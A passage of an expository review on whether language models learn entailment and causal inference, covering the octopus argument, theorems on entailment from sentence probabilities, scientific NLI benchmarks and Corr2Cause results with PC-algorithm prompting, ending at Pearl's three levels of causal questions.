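OpenAI's proof about quantum parallel repetition is a similar case. It concerns how fast the chance of winning many copies of a game at once shrinks when the players share quantum particles. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls proving a weaker version in 2016 and trying GPT-5.5 on the full problem, without much progress, about a month before OpenAI's proof appeared. GPT-5.5's failure in that attempt was a poor guide to what a system could do a few weeks later.

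These proofs show that systems built on LLMs can carry out long deductions. They provide much less evidence about the pretrained representations, because the network only has to propose steps that are often good. The written text holds the intermediate results, the search allows for failed attempts, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. For the same reason, BERT's failure on SimpleLogic is evidence only about a single pass by one trained encoder, not about systems that can write out steps, retry and check them.

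Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the original sentence. For a theorem, specialists can compare the two. When an LLM translates an everyday premise and hypothesis into logic, a mistranslation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim.

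## What predicting text can teach about entailment

Everything a pretrained-only model represents about meaning comes from patterns in text. The failures described so far could be faults of particular models, datasets or training methods. A more general argument is that text prediction could never teach a model what sentences mean, however well it predicts.

### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker is trying to communicate. A model trained only to predict strings can process the words "Open the window!" but has no access to the window they refer to. Bender and Koller therefore conclude that such a model has "a priori no way to learn meaning", no matter how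 much text it processes.

Bender and Koller distinguish what a speaker intends from a sentence's standing meaning, which stays constant across contexts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls these speaker meaning and linguistic meaning. Entailment depends mainly on linguistic meaning, and Bender and Koller think a model can't learn either kind of meaning from form alone.

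Their thought experiment has two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that speaker's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help.

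Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 what to do when chased by a bear, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current LLMs give sensible advice. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, since the web is full of advice about bears, while the octopus in their thought experiment had only two people's messages to learn from. But they also expected imitation to break down because people keep raising new topics, and that expectation looks weaker now that LLM-based systems have proved open conjectures.

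The argument applies fully only to models trained on text prediction alone. Bender and Koller exempt models trained on NLI datasets, because the labels state a relation between the sentences and so supply more than form. The argument also does not fully apply to most LLMs in use, which have been trained on human feedback as well, and many on images.

The dispute began before the paper, and Julian Michael's 2020 essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces it to a Twitter discussion in 2018. In a section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues write that they know of no definitive reason why foundation models could not come to understand language, and that scepticism about future models may be premature.

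The most developed reply is that people write for a purpose, so what they write reflects facts about the world. For example, after the line `x = 3`, a programmer might add the check `assert x == 3`, which stops the program if the two sides differ. Programmers write checks that they expect to pass, so the text is evidence that `x` and `3` have the same value. Bender and Koller accept that this is a weak form of contact with meaning, but say that a human designer would have to equip the learner to recognise such checks.

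### What assertions can and cannot teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much a learner could get from checks like these. They gave it more help than any corpus would. The learner can ask an oracle that is always right whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. From a finite number of answers, it must build a representation of each expression. A second program, without the oracle, must then be able to tell from the representations and the context whether two expressions are equal. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation and use it as their definition of understanding.

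Emulation is always possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and asks an oracle whether each one equals "2+6". The first match is "8", so the learner uses the position of "8" in the list to represent "2+6". "4+4" gets the same position and "2+5" gets a different one. A similar method works for entailment if the oracle tests for entailment instead of equality, but the representations become enormous.

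Emulation can fail when the value of an expression depends on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programming languages that differ only in a hidden constant $M$, which may be any whole number or infinity. Each program sets a number $n$ and defines an expression, `leq()`, that is true if $n < M$. The learner must represent `leq()` well enough to tell when it equals `True`.

Suppose the learner asks about $n = 1$, 10 and 1,000 and gets the answer "yes" each time. These answers are the same whether $M$ is infinite or 1,001, so the learner builds the same representation in both cases. That representation must be wrong in one of them when $n$ is 2,000. Asking more questions only moves the problem to larger numbers.

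Context-dependence blocks learning here only because infinitely many languages remain possible. Anyone who knows $M$ can easily evaluate all the programs. Some English expressions, such as pronouns, also have values that vary with context, and Merrill and colleagues sketch an English version in which "it" refers to an unstated number. They expect natural language to be harder to emulate than code but say that their proofs do not cover it.

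The theorem also requires the learner to be right for every $n$. If $n$ never exceeds a million, a learner can find $M$ with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. The proof depends on what can be learned from the answers, so a person limited to the same questions would fail too. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could learn English well enough to judge ordinary inferences.

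### Entailment from the probabilities of sentences

Text also shows how often people follow one sentence with another. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) set out to prove that entailment can be worked out from these frequencies if speakers are truthful and avoid redundancy. After "I have two cats", such a speaker might add "One is orange", but not "I don't have a cat", which would be a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which would be redundant.

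They begin with a very simple speaker, who picks at random among the sentences they believe, with stopping as one of the options. Write $p(xy)$ for the probability that a text begins with sentence $x$ followed by $y$. Then $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

Suppose a third of speakers have no cats, a third have one and a third have two. The only sentences are "I have two cats" ($x$) and "I have a cat" ($y$), and $y$ is true of anyone with at least one cat.

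| Speaker | True options | $x$ then $y$ | $x$ then $x$ | $y$ then $x$ | $y$ then $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cats | stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One cat | $y$, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Two cats | $x$, $y$, stop | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Average | | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.120 |

Suppose $x$ is "I have two cats" and $y$ is "I have a cat". The sequences "$x$ then $y$" and "$x$ then $x$" are equally probable, so $x$ entails $y$. But "$y$ then $x$" is less probable than "$y$ then $y$", because people with one cat can truthfully say $y$ but not $x$, so $y$ does not entail $x$.

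Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues' main theorem uses what they call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to be informative without wasting words. A speaker with beliefs $w$ who has already said $x$ goes on to say $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\bigl(\alpha\, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\bigr)$$

Here $I$ is how much $y$ tells a listener who has already taken in $x$, $c(y)$ is the effort that $y$ costs, and $\alpha$ is the weight on being informative. Writing \$ for the end of the text, the test is that $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

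$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

Each side is the probability of saying $y$ divided by the probability of stopping. After "I have two cats", neither saying "I have a cat" nor stopping tells the listener anything new, so the information terms are zero and the ratio depends only on the cost terms. The same is true when "I have a cat" is repeated, with the same cost terms, so the ratio is the same. If a redundant "I have a cat" is a tenth as likely as stopping, both sides equal 0.1.

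In the other direction, the left side compares the probability that a speaker who has said "I have a cat" adds "I have two cats" with the probability that they stop there. If the speaker has two cats, the second sentence gives new information, so they are more likely to add it than a pointless remark. Someone with one cat would never add it. The left side averages over both kinds of speaker, so it will usually differ from the ratio for a pointless sentence.

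*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an erratum to the 2022 theorem. The two sides of the test can also match when $y$ nearly contradicts $x$, meaning that the two are rarely true together. A match therefore follows from entailment but identifies it only if such pairs are rare.

The proof also depends on assumptions that real speakers and models break.

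| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers say only what they believe | A continuation they think false has probability zero | People write fiction, jokes and lies |
| Listeners take in everything the first time | An entailed sentence adds no information | People repeat themselves for emphasis, or in case the listener missed something |
| A sentence costs the same effort in any context | The costs on the two sides cancel | A conclusion is easier to follow after an explanation |
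| Speakers want to be informative about the world in general | Any new information makes a sentence likelier | People keep to a topic or answer a particular question |
| The predicted probabilities are exact | The test uses $p(yy)$, the probability of saying a sentence twice | People rarely do this, so a model has little data to learn it from |

Speakers don't have to be right, since the proof uses only what they believe.

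Running the test by counting sentences in a corpus would be impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimated that four-word sentences would require about $10^{10}$ sentences of text, roughly GPT-3's training data, and that ten-word sentences would require ten million times as much. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences that never occur in its training data, and this worked in a simulation with seven possible utterances. But Merrill and colleagues doubted that the neural models of 2022 would estimate the probabilities of strings like $yy$ well enough for the test to work on English.

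The theorem answers only part of Bender and Koller's argument. Judging whether one sentence entails another is one kind of semantic ability, and some philosophers would count it as the whole of meaning. But the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could have this ability, and work out that "I have two coconuts" entails "I have a coconut", without being able to recognise a coconut.

### The test on real models

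The 2024 study applied the test to models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B. Merrill and colleagues took logarithms and moved everything to one side:

$$\hat{E}(x,y) = \log p(xy) - \log p(x\$) - \log p(yy) + \log p(y\$)$$

A score of zero should indicate entailment, and a higher score a neutral pair. Contradictions should score lowest. The models received no labels or instructions and supplied only the four probabilities. On RTE, MNLI, WANLI and ANLI's third round, the score separated entailed pairs from the others better than both guessing and a baseline based on sentence length. Models that predicted ordinary web text more accurately also separated the pairs better.

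But the models scored entailed sentences as more likely continuations than non-entailed ones, whereas the theory predicts that speakers avoid entailed sentences. This remained broadly true after the researchers removed all the contradictions. On sentences generated to test one construction at a time, the direction of the difference varied.

| Construction | Premise | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction |
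|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" and "or" | I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | As predicted |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | At least three of the crops failed. | Mostly as predicted |
| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | Reversed |
| Passives | Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | Reversed |
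| Indirect objects | Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Liam baked Noah. | Reversed |

The quantifier result doesn't really conflict with the theory, because "None of the crops failed" contradicts the premise and should score lowest. Passives show the clearest reversal, since "Olivia was seen" neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it.

Merrill and colleagues tested whether people are more redundant than the theory allows, using runs of six consecutive sentences from books, news, reviews and other text. They used two fine-tuned classifiers to detect whether the first five sentences entailed the sixth, then checked the cases that both classified as entailment. Between 0.24% and 1.88% of the sixth sentences followed from the previous five. On the researchers' cautious assumptions, a Gricean speaker would produce such a sentence at most once in about 22,000, so the observed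 rates are 50 to 400 times that limit.

About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated something. One reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer, then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a verdict on oysters after several sentences about their faults. The share of repetitions may be an overestimate, because classifiers of this kind rely on word overlap and would detect repeated wording more easily than a conclusion in new words.

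Merrill and colleagues tested whether people repeat themselves because listeners sometimes miss things. If so, repeating the premise several times should restore the predicted direction, but the direction stayed reversed with five repetitions. The test became somewhat more accurate, but adding blank spaces produced a similar gain, so the repetitions probably helped only by giving the model more tokens to compute with.

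They prefer an account based on explanation. Suppose hearing $x$ first makes $y$ easier to process, and call the effort saved $\Delta(x,y)$. The score then becomes

$$\hat{E}(x,y) = E(x,y) + \Delta(x,y) - \Delta(y,y)$$

where $E(x,y)$ is the score the original theory predicts. A premise that entails a sentence often explains it too, and if the saving is large enough, entailed sentences will score higher than neutral ones. As a check, they added irrelevant sentences to the premise, which should weaken the explanation. The entailment score fell in all the models of around 70 billion parameters, but smaller models gave inconsistent results. The account does not yet say when the saving should outweigh redundancy, so it can't predict which constructions will reverse.

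Word overlap could also explain part of the reversal. Entailed hypotheses in MNLI often reuse the premise's words, which makes them more likely continuations whether or not the model represents entailment. Overlap is probably not the full explanation, because in the passive items both hypotheses share the same number of words with the premise. Merrill and colleagues also acknowledge that errors in the models' probability estimates could have caused the reversal.

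The study shows that text prediction gives a model some information about entailment before any fine-tuning, but not that the model draws inferences. An experiment on BERT suggests that pretraining does not teach this. Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, inserted sentences such as "A bird can fly" into BERT's training data at 20 points during pretraining. After a single update, they checked whether BERT had also become more likely to complete "A robin can" with "fly". If pretraining teaches a model to draw such inferences, this effect should grow during pretraining. By the end, the update raised the probability of the correct word no more than that of an unrelated control word.

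Porada and colleagues conclude that BERT acquires such facts from words that occur together. Their result concerns what BERT stores in its weights after one small update. A model might still combine "birds can fly" and "robins are birds" when both sentences are in its input, as in NLI.

### Unfamiliar subjects and pattern recognition

The theorems concern what a perfect predictor could learn, while the current dispute is mostly about how to interpret the scores of real ones. Lappin argues that the models match patterns, citing their weak transfer to unfamiliar material and BERT's high scores on corrupted sentences. But Lappin rejects both the view that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" returning their training data and the view that they have general intelligence.

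The main recent evidence on transfer comes from *MSciNLI* (Sadat and Caragea, 2024), a dataset of sentence pairs from computer science papers. Sadat and Caragea labelled about 127,000 training pairs automatically from linking words. If the second sentence began with "Therefore", the program labelled the pair "reasoning" and deleted the word. The other labels are "contrasting", "entailment" and "neutral". Expert annotators checked the test pairs. "Entailment" here covers any pair in which one sentence generalises, specifies or restates the other, so unlike in ordinary NLI, the label doesn't show which sentence follows from the other.

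RoBERTa scored 77.2, averaged over the four labels. Lappin points to its two-point loss on an unfamiliar branch of computer science and to the gap between RoBERTa and people, since experts scored 89.3. But non-experts scored 79.8, less than three points above RoBERTa. Subject knowledge therefore affected people's scores much more than the unfamiliar branch affected RoBERTa's.

*A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (Shaik, Sadat and colleagues, 2025) widened the test with 2,700 pairs from psychology, engineering and public health. The table shows how models fine-tuned only on the computer science pairs did on both sets.

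| Model | Computer science | Psychology, engineering and public health |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.2 | 67.9 |
| SciBERT | 76.5 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa | 77.2 | 75.4 |

SciBERT has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on scientific papers instead of books and Wikipedia. Its score did not drop on the new fields, while BERT's dropped more than five points. The two test sets may differ in difficulty, so small differences between the columns mean little. But if BERT's drop came only from learning the wrong patterns during fine-tuning, SciBERT should have dropped about as much, since it was fine-tuned on the same data. Familiarity with scientific language seems to have mattered more.

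LLMs did much worse. Phi-3, the best open model in Shaik and colleagues' study, scored 57.2. It was given only a one-line description of each label and at most four examples, while the encoders had learned from more than 100,000 pairs how linking words map to labels. All the open LLMs in the two studies date from 2024 or earlier. Lappin's argument also draws on planning puzzles, where GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did worse as the number of items grew, but nobody tested people on the same puzzles.

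Others think benchmark scores cannot settle the question either way, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded about MNLI. Bender and Koller would not accept even a perfect score as proof, because they define meaning by its link to the world. Someone who defines understanding as reliable judgement about what follows from what would accept behavioural evidence, provided that the model could not get the answers any other way.

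Lappin's view predicts that models should do much worse on material unlike their training data. The LLMs' high scores on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new, cue-free Wikipedia items count against it. But those items are in an ordinary encyclopedic style, and a test on specialist text written after the models' training would be harder to pass by recognising familiar patterns.

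## Judging causal claims from stated correlations

Deciding whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations is an inference task. Some patterns of correlation settle a causal question, and research on causal discovery has identified which ones, though the link between ice-cream sales and drownings does not show that one causes the other. Researchers can therefore test whether models meet the causal requirement using items with exact answers. They can also name the variables with letters so that models can't rely on remembered facts.

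### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop. Two arrows can connect three variables in three basic ways.

| Shape | Graph | Example | A and C overall | A and C when B is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → B → C | Rain wets the road, and wet roads cause crashes | Correlated | Independent |
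| Fork | A ← B → C | Hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and drownings | Correlated | Independent |
| Collider | A → B ← C | Burnt toast and house fires both set off the smoke alarm | Independent | Correlated |

Fixing B means comparing only cases where B has the same value. On days that are equally hot, ice-cream sales say nothing about drownings.

Conditioning on a collider, by contrast, can make two independent causes correlated. Suppose toast burns on 10% of days, a fire independently breaks out on 1%, and either one sets off the alarm. The alarm then rings on 10.9% of days, and the chance of a fire on such a day is 0.01/0.109, or about 9%. If the cook then finds burnt toast, the chance falls back to 1%, because the toast already explains the alarm. Toast and fire are therefore correlated among days when the alarm rings.

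The chain, the fork, and the reversed chain, A ← B ← C, have the same pattern in the table, so correlations alone cannot distinguish them, however much data there is. The collider implies a different pattern, so it can be identified. Graphs that imply exactly the same independences form an equivalence class. Two graphs belong to the same class if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other.

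These results assume that no unlisted variable is a common cause of the listed ones. They also assume that variables are independent only when the graph makes them so, which rules out, for example, two effects that cancel exactly.

### Corr2Cause

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, turned these rules into an inference dataset called Corr2Cause. A program generated every causal graph with two to six variables, removed duplicates that differed only in variable names, and sorted the remaining 6,325 graphs into 2,376 equivalence classes. Each premise describes one class by listing which variables are correlated and which are independent, and states that no other variables are involved.

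The hypothesis makes one of six claims about two of the variables. It may state that one directly causes the other, in either direction, that one causes the other through something else, again in either direction, that they have a common cause, or that they have a common effect. If $s$ is the premise and $h$ the hypothesis, the label is

$$\text{valid} \iff h \text{ holds in every graph that fits } s$$

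Anything else is invalid, so this label covers both neutral pairs and contradictions, as "not entailment" does in RTE and WNLI.

Take the premise that A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B, with the hypothesis "A directly causes C". A and B are independent, so no arrow links them. The other two pairs are correlated and nothing makes them independent, so each has an arrow. That leaves four possible graphs:

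| Graph | Would A and B be independent? | Fits the premise? |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | No | No |
| A ← C ← B | No | No |
| A ← C → B | No | No |
| A → C ← B | Yes | Yes |

A directly causes C in the only graph that fits, so the hypothesis is valid. If the premise is instead that A and B are correlated but independent given C, the first three graphs fit and the collider doesn't. A directly causes C in only one of those three, so the same hypothesis is invalid.

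None of the 12 items with two variables is valid, since a single correlation is not enough to tell which variable is the cause. Of the 90 items with three variables, only three are valid, and all three come from the collider. Of all 207,972 items in the dataset, 18.57% are valid. The test set has 1,162 items.

### Scores near chance in 2023

Because most items are invalid, a model that always answers "no" is about 85% accurate. Jin and colleagues therefore report F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of valid claims that it accepts:

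$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models without training them on the task, including six encoders fine-tuned on MNLI. They report an F1 of 20.4 for a random baseline. Always answering "yes" is a stricter baseline, with an F1 of 26.4, and always answering "no" gives 0.

| System | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned on MNLI | 33.4 | 31.6 | 35.4 |
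| GPT-4 | 29.1 | 20.9 | 47.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 26.8 | 15.5 | 99.4 |
| Always "yes" | 26.4 | 15.2 | 100 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI | 22.8 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 27.8 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 2.8 | 7.2 | 1.8 |

Seven of the 17 models scored above 26.4, but five of them answered "yes" to about 80% or more of the items. Training on MNLI did not prepare the encoders for the task. Asking GPT-3.5 to think step by step and showing it two worked examples raised its F1 by only four points.

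GPT-4's answers depended heavily on the kind of claim. It accepted none of the valid claims of direct causation, but it accepted about 86% of the claims that two variables have a common cause, though only about one in ten of these was valid. A model would give similar answers if it applied "correlation is not causation" as a blanket rule and inferred a common cause from any correlation, without checking whether the stated independences allow one.

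### Fine-tuning and its collapse

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned 17 models on the 205,734 training items and tested them on two versions of the test set, altered in ways that don't affect the correct labels. One version reworded the hypotheses, for example by changing "directly causes" to "directly affects". The other renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X.

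| Fine-tuned model | Original F1 | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa large, first trained on MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 94.3 | 60.3 | 44.0 |
| LLaMA 7B | 92.0 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| BERT base, first trained on MNLI | 89.9 | 65.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

The renaming test is especially telling because changing a variable's letter does not change a claim's meaning. Like "nobody" in SNLI, some phrases in the data are cues to the label. For example, "a cause for" and "for D but" occur mostly in invalid claims. After the renaming, RoBERTa still did fairly well on direct causes, common causes and common effects. But it accepted only 30% and 18% of the valid claims of indirect causation in the two phrasings, down from at least 94% in both. As with the encoders trained on artificial logic problems, a near-perfect score came from a method that worked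 only on data like the training data.

Training on other causal problems improves performance on Corr2Cause to some extent. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small LLMs on 66,603 generated problems of 18 kinds, most of which supply the causal graph and ask for a probability. They then tested the models on Corr2Cause, which was not in the training data. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 32.3 to 47.7, and Olmo 3 7B's from 22.4 to 35.4. These gains can't come from learning Corr2Cause's phrasing, but the models are still far from reliable.

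### Giving the model a procedure

A computer program can answer every Corr2Cause item with the Peter–Clark (PC) algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery. It has four stages:

1. Link every pair of variables, then remove the link between any two that are independent, either outright or with other variables fixed. The remaining links, without arrowheads, are called the skeleton.
2. Find the colliders. If X and Y are not linked but are both linked to Z, and Z was not among the variables fixed to make them independent, then the arrows run X → Z ← Y.
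3. Add every arrowhead that is now forced, because the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider.
4. Check whether the claim holds whichever way the undecided arrows point.

LLMs do better when the prompt takes them through these stages. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, broke the algorithm into sub-questions and put each answer into the next prompt. This improved the scores of five LLMs, and the gains remained after renaming and rewording. Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025), in *Structured Thinking Matters*, had Qwen3-32B turn the premise into a graph of correlations before answering, which raised its F1 from 32.7 to 48.3.

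Reasoning models brought a much larger improvement. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) first described the whole algorithm in a single prompt, then gave each stage its own prompt and used a small program to pass the results from one stage to the next.

| Model | One prompt, F1 | Four prompts, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
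| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6 | 65.3 |

With four prompts, o3-mini wrote about 11,000 tokens per item instead of 4,000, so part of the gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than from the division into stages. Its F1 was 1.00 for the skeleton, 0.99 for the colliders, 0.95 for the forced arrowheads and 0.84 for the final judgement. Mistakes carry over from earlier stages to later ones, but the largest drop comes at the final judgement, where the model has to consider every graph that remains possible.

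Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar also compared the distilled reasoning model's written steps with the answers of the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B it was built from, using about 100 items on which Llama got the skeleton wrong and the reasoning model got it right. The reasoning model wrote 66 small steps on average and often returned to a link it had already decided, with phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on".

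One stated independence is enough to remove a link, but the premise contained an average of 2.9 such statements for the pairs Llama got wrong and 4.1 for the pairs it got right. Llama seemed to rely on repetition, which suggests that it was not applying the rule.

The evidence that rechecking produces the right answers is weaker. Llama also failed more often on the links that the reasoning model revisited most, but this may only mean that both models found the same links hard. The choice of items also overstates the reasoning model's performance, since its F1 on the skeleton was only 0.83 over the full test set.

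### Writing the graph down first

The most detailed recent results come from Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*. Their method has the model fill in a fixed form listing the links, colliders and arrows, then judge the claim against the completed form, all without an outside program. The comparison prompt also explains the PC algorithm but asks for the answer in one go.

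| Model | Test items | One prompt, F1 | Graph first, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Original (average of three runs) | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Renamed variables | 72.3 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Reworded claims | 75.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Original | 75.9 | 85.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Original | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Original | 85.4 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Original | 39.2 | 59.6 |

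Renaming and rewording lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by about five points at most, while they lowered the fine-tuned RoBERTa's by 27 and 39. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what LLMs can now do on this task.

The one-prompt method goes wrong on a test item with five variables, where the claim is that A and C have a common effect. The stated independences remove the links A–B, B–D, C–E and D–E. A and B are independent without conditioning on any other variable, and both are linked to C and to E, so A → C ← B and A → E ← B. The link between C and D must be C → D, because D → C would make C a collider between B and D, which the premise rules out. The link between A and D must be A → D, because D → A would complete the loop A → C → D → A. D is therefore an effect of both A and C, and the claim is valid.

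With one prompt, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters and answered "no" after deciding that A and D could not be linked. It had treated A as a collider on the path B → E ← A → D, but the collider is E, where the arrows meet. When the same model filled in the form first, it found the right graph and accepted the claim.

The form of the analysis seems to matter. When Sun and colleagues let the model write its analysis as ordinary prose and answer in a second turn, its F1 was 67.6, below the one-prompt method's 73.0 in the same run, mainly because it wrongly accepted many more claims. Adding a turn is therefore not enough. The procedure matters even more, since replacing the PC instructions with a bare request for a causal analysis cut the graph-first method's score from 86.4 to 36.2.

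They also tested whether the answer depends on the graph by changing the graph and leaving the claim alone. In 192 items, they removed the premise and replaced the correct graph with another valid one that reverses the label. The model's answer changed to match in 90% of cases, while reordering the entries changed it in only 1%. This is good evidence for the second sense of the causal requirement, namely that the features that should decide the answer do cause it. But when the premise was still visible and contradicted the new graph, the answer followed the graph in only 28% of cases.

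Most of the remaining errors occur when the model builds the graph. On 128 items, giving the model a correct graph raised its accuracy from 93.0% to 96.9%, and the whole gain came from six items where it had failed to produce a usable graph itself.

The one-prompt method does much worse on larger problems. On 300 random problems with seven variables, one more than the benchmark's maximum, Qwen3.5-27B scored 28.4 with one prompt and 91.9 with the graph-first method. The limit of about 33,000 tokens may have cut short some of the longer one-prompt answers. On problems with eight variables, the scores were 9.3 and 60.0, though only 20 of those 168 claims were valid. Corr2Cause has been public since 2023, so a model could have seen its items in training. The graph-first score on the seven-variable problems is some evidence that the method does not rely on memory.

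Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, report a higher F1 of 93.2 for GLM-5.1, but the result isn't comparable with these scores. Their system asks the LLM what would happen if someone changed a variable, and an outside program uses the answers to choose among candidate graphs. They motivate this design by saying that a chain and a fork require opposite labels, but in Corr2Cause the two have the same premise and therefore the same label. They describe a test set of 7,524 items, which is the number of five-variable items in the benchmark's training set. Their extension to 24 variables contains only invalid claims, so always answering "no" would score 100%, while their best system scored between 83% and 86%.

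### Following a procedure and finding causes

A good score on Corr2Cause shows that a model can apply a known procedure to stated facts and check a claim against every case those facts allow. This is a logical task about causation, closer to forward chaining than to science. Most models of 2023 lacked this ability. The prompts behind the high scores name the algorithm and describe its steps, so the models did not have to work out how independence bears on causation.

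Finding causes in the world involves difficulties that the benchmark deliberately leaves out. A researcher has to choose which variables to measure, and can only estimate from a limited sample whether two of them are independent. One wrong independence test early in the PC algorithm can reverse several arrows in the causal graph.

The benchmark's labels depend even more on the assumption of a closed system, with no hidden causes. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite some items as everyday stories. In one, eating junk food and watching television are each correlated with obesity but independent of each other. Under the benchmark's rules, it follows that junk food directly affects obesity, because a collider produces this pattern. But if stressful jobs lead people to eat more junk food and also, through lost sleep, to gain weight, junk food could have no effect on obesity and the three stated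 facts would still hold. A careful reader who found those facts in a newspaper report should therefore call the claim neutral. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they excluded hidden causes, and they suggest a harder version of the dataset based on an algorithm that allows for them.

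## Interventions, counterfactuals and the "causal parrot" argument

Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell which causes fit a set of correlations. Many practical questions go further and concern what would happen if someone acted, or what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining.

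### One hospital, three questions

Suppose a hospital treated 200 patients for an infection and gave a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Illness on admission | Treatment | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Drug | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Mild | No drug | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Severe | Drug | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Severe | No drug | 20 | 6 | 30% |

A question about seeing asks how often the patients who took the drug recovered:

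$$P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}) = \frac{18+40}{100} = 0.58 \qquad P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no drug}) = \frac{64+6}{100} = 0.70$$

A question about doing asks how many patients would recover if the hospital gave the drug to everyone, which Pearl writes as $do(\text{drug})$. Severity is a confounder here, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Giving everyone the drug removes severity's influence on who gets it. The calculation must therefore weight the mild and severe groups by their shares of all patients (half each), not by their shares of the patients who happened to get the drug (20% and 80%). If $z$ stands for severity, then

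$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{drug})) = \sum_z P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}, z)\,P(z) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

Without the drug, the same sum is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$. The drug raises the recovery rate by 15 points, although the recovery rate was 12 points lower among patients who took it than among those who did not. The formula is valid only if treatment and recovery have no common cause other than severity.

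A question about imagining, also called a counterfactual, concerns a case that has already happened. For example, if a severe patient took the drug and did not recover, would that patient have recovered without it? The recovery rates don't determine the answer. If 30 in every 100 severe patients recover either way, 20 recover only with the drug and 50 never recover, the answer is no. If instead 50 recover only with the drug, 30 only without it and 20 never, then 30 of the 50 patients who took the drug and did not recover would have recovered without it. Recovery rates are 50% with the drug and 30% without it in both cases, so even a perfect experiment could not distinguish them.

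### What the theorem implies for a model trained on text

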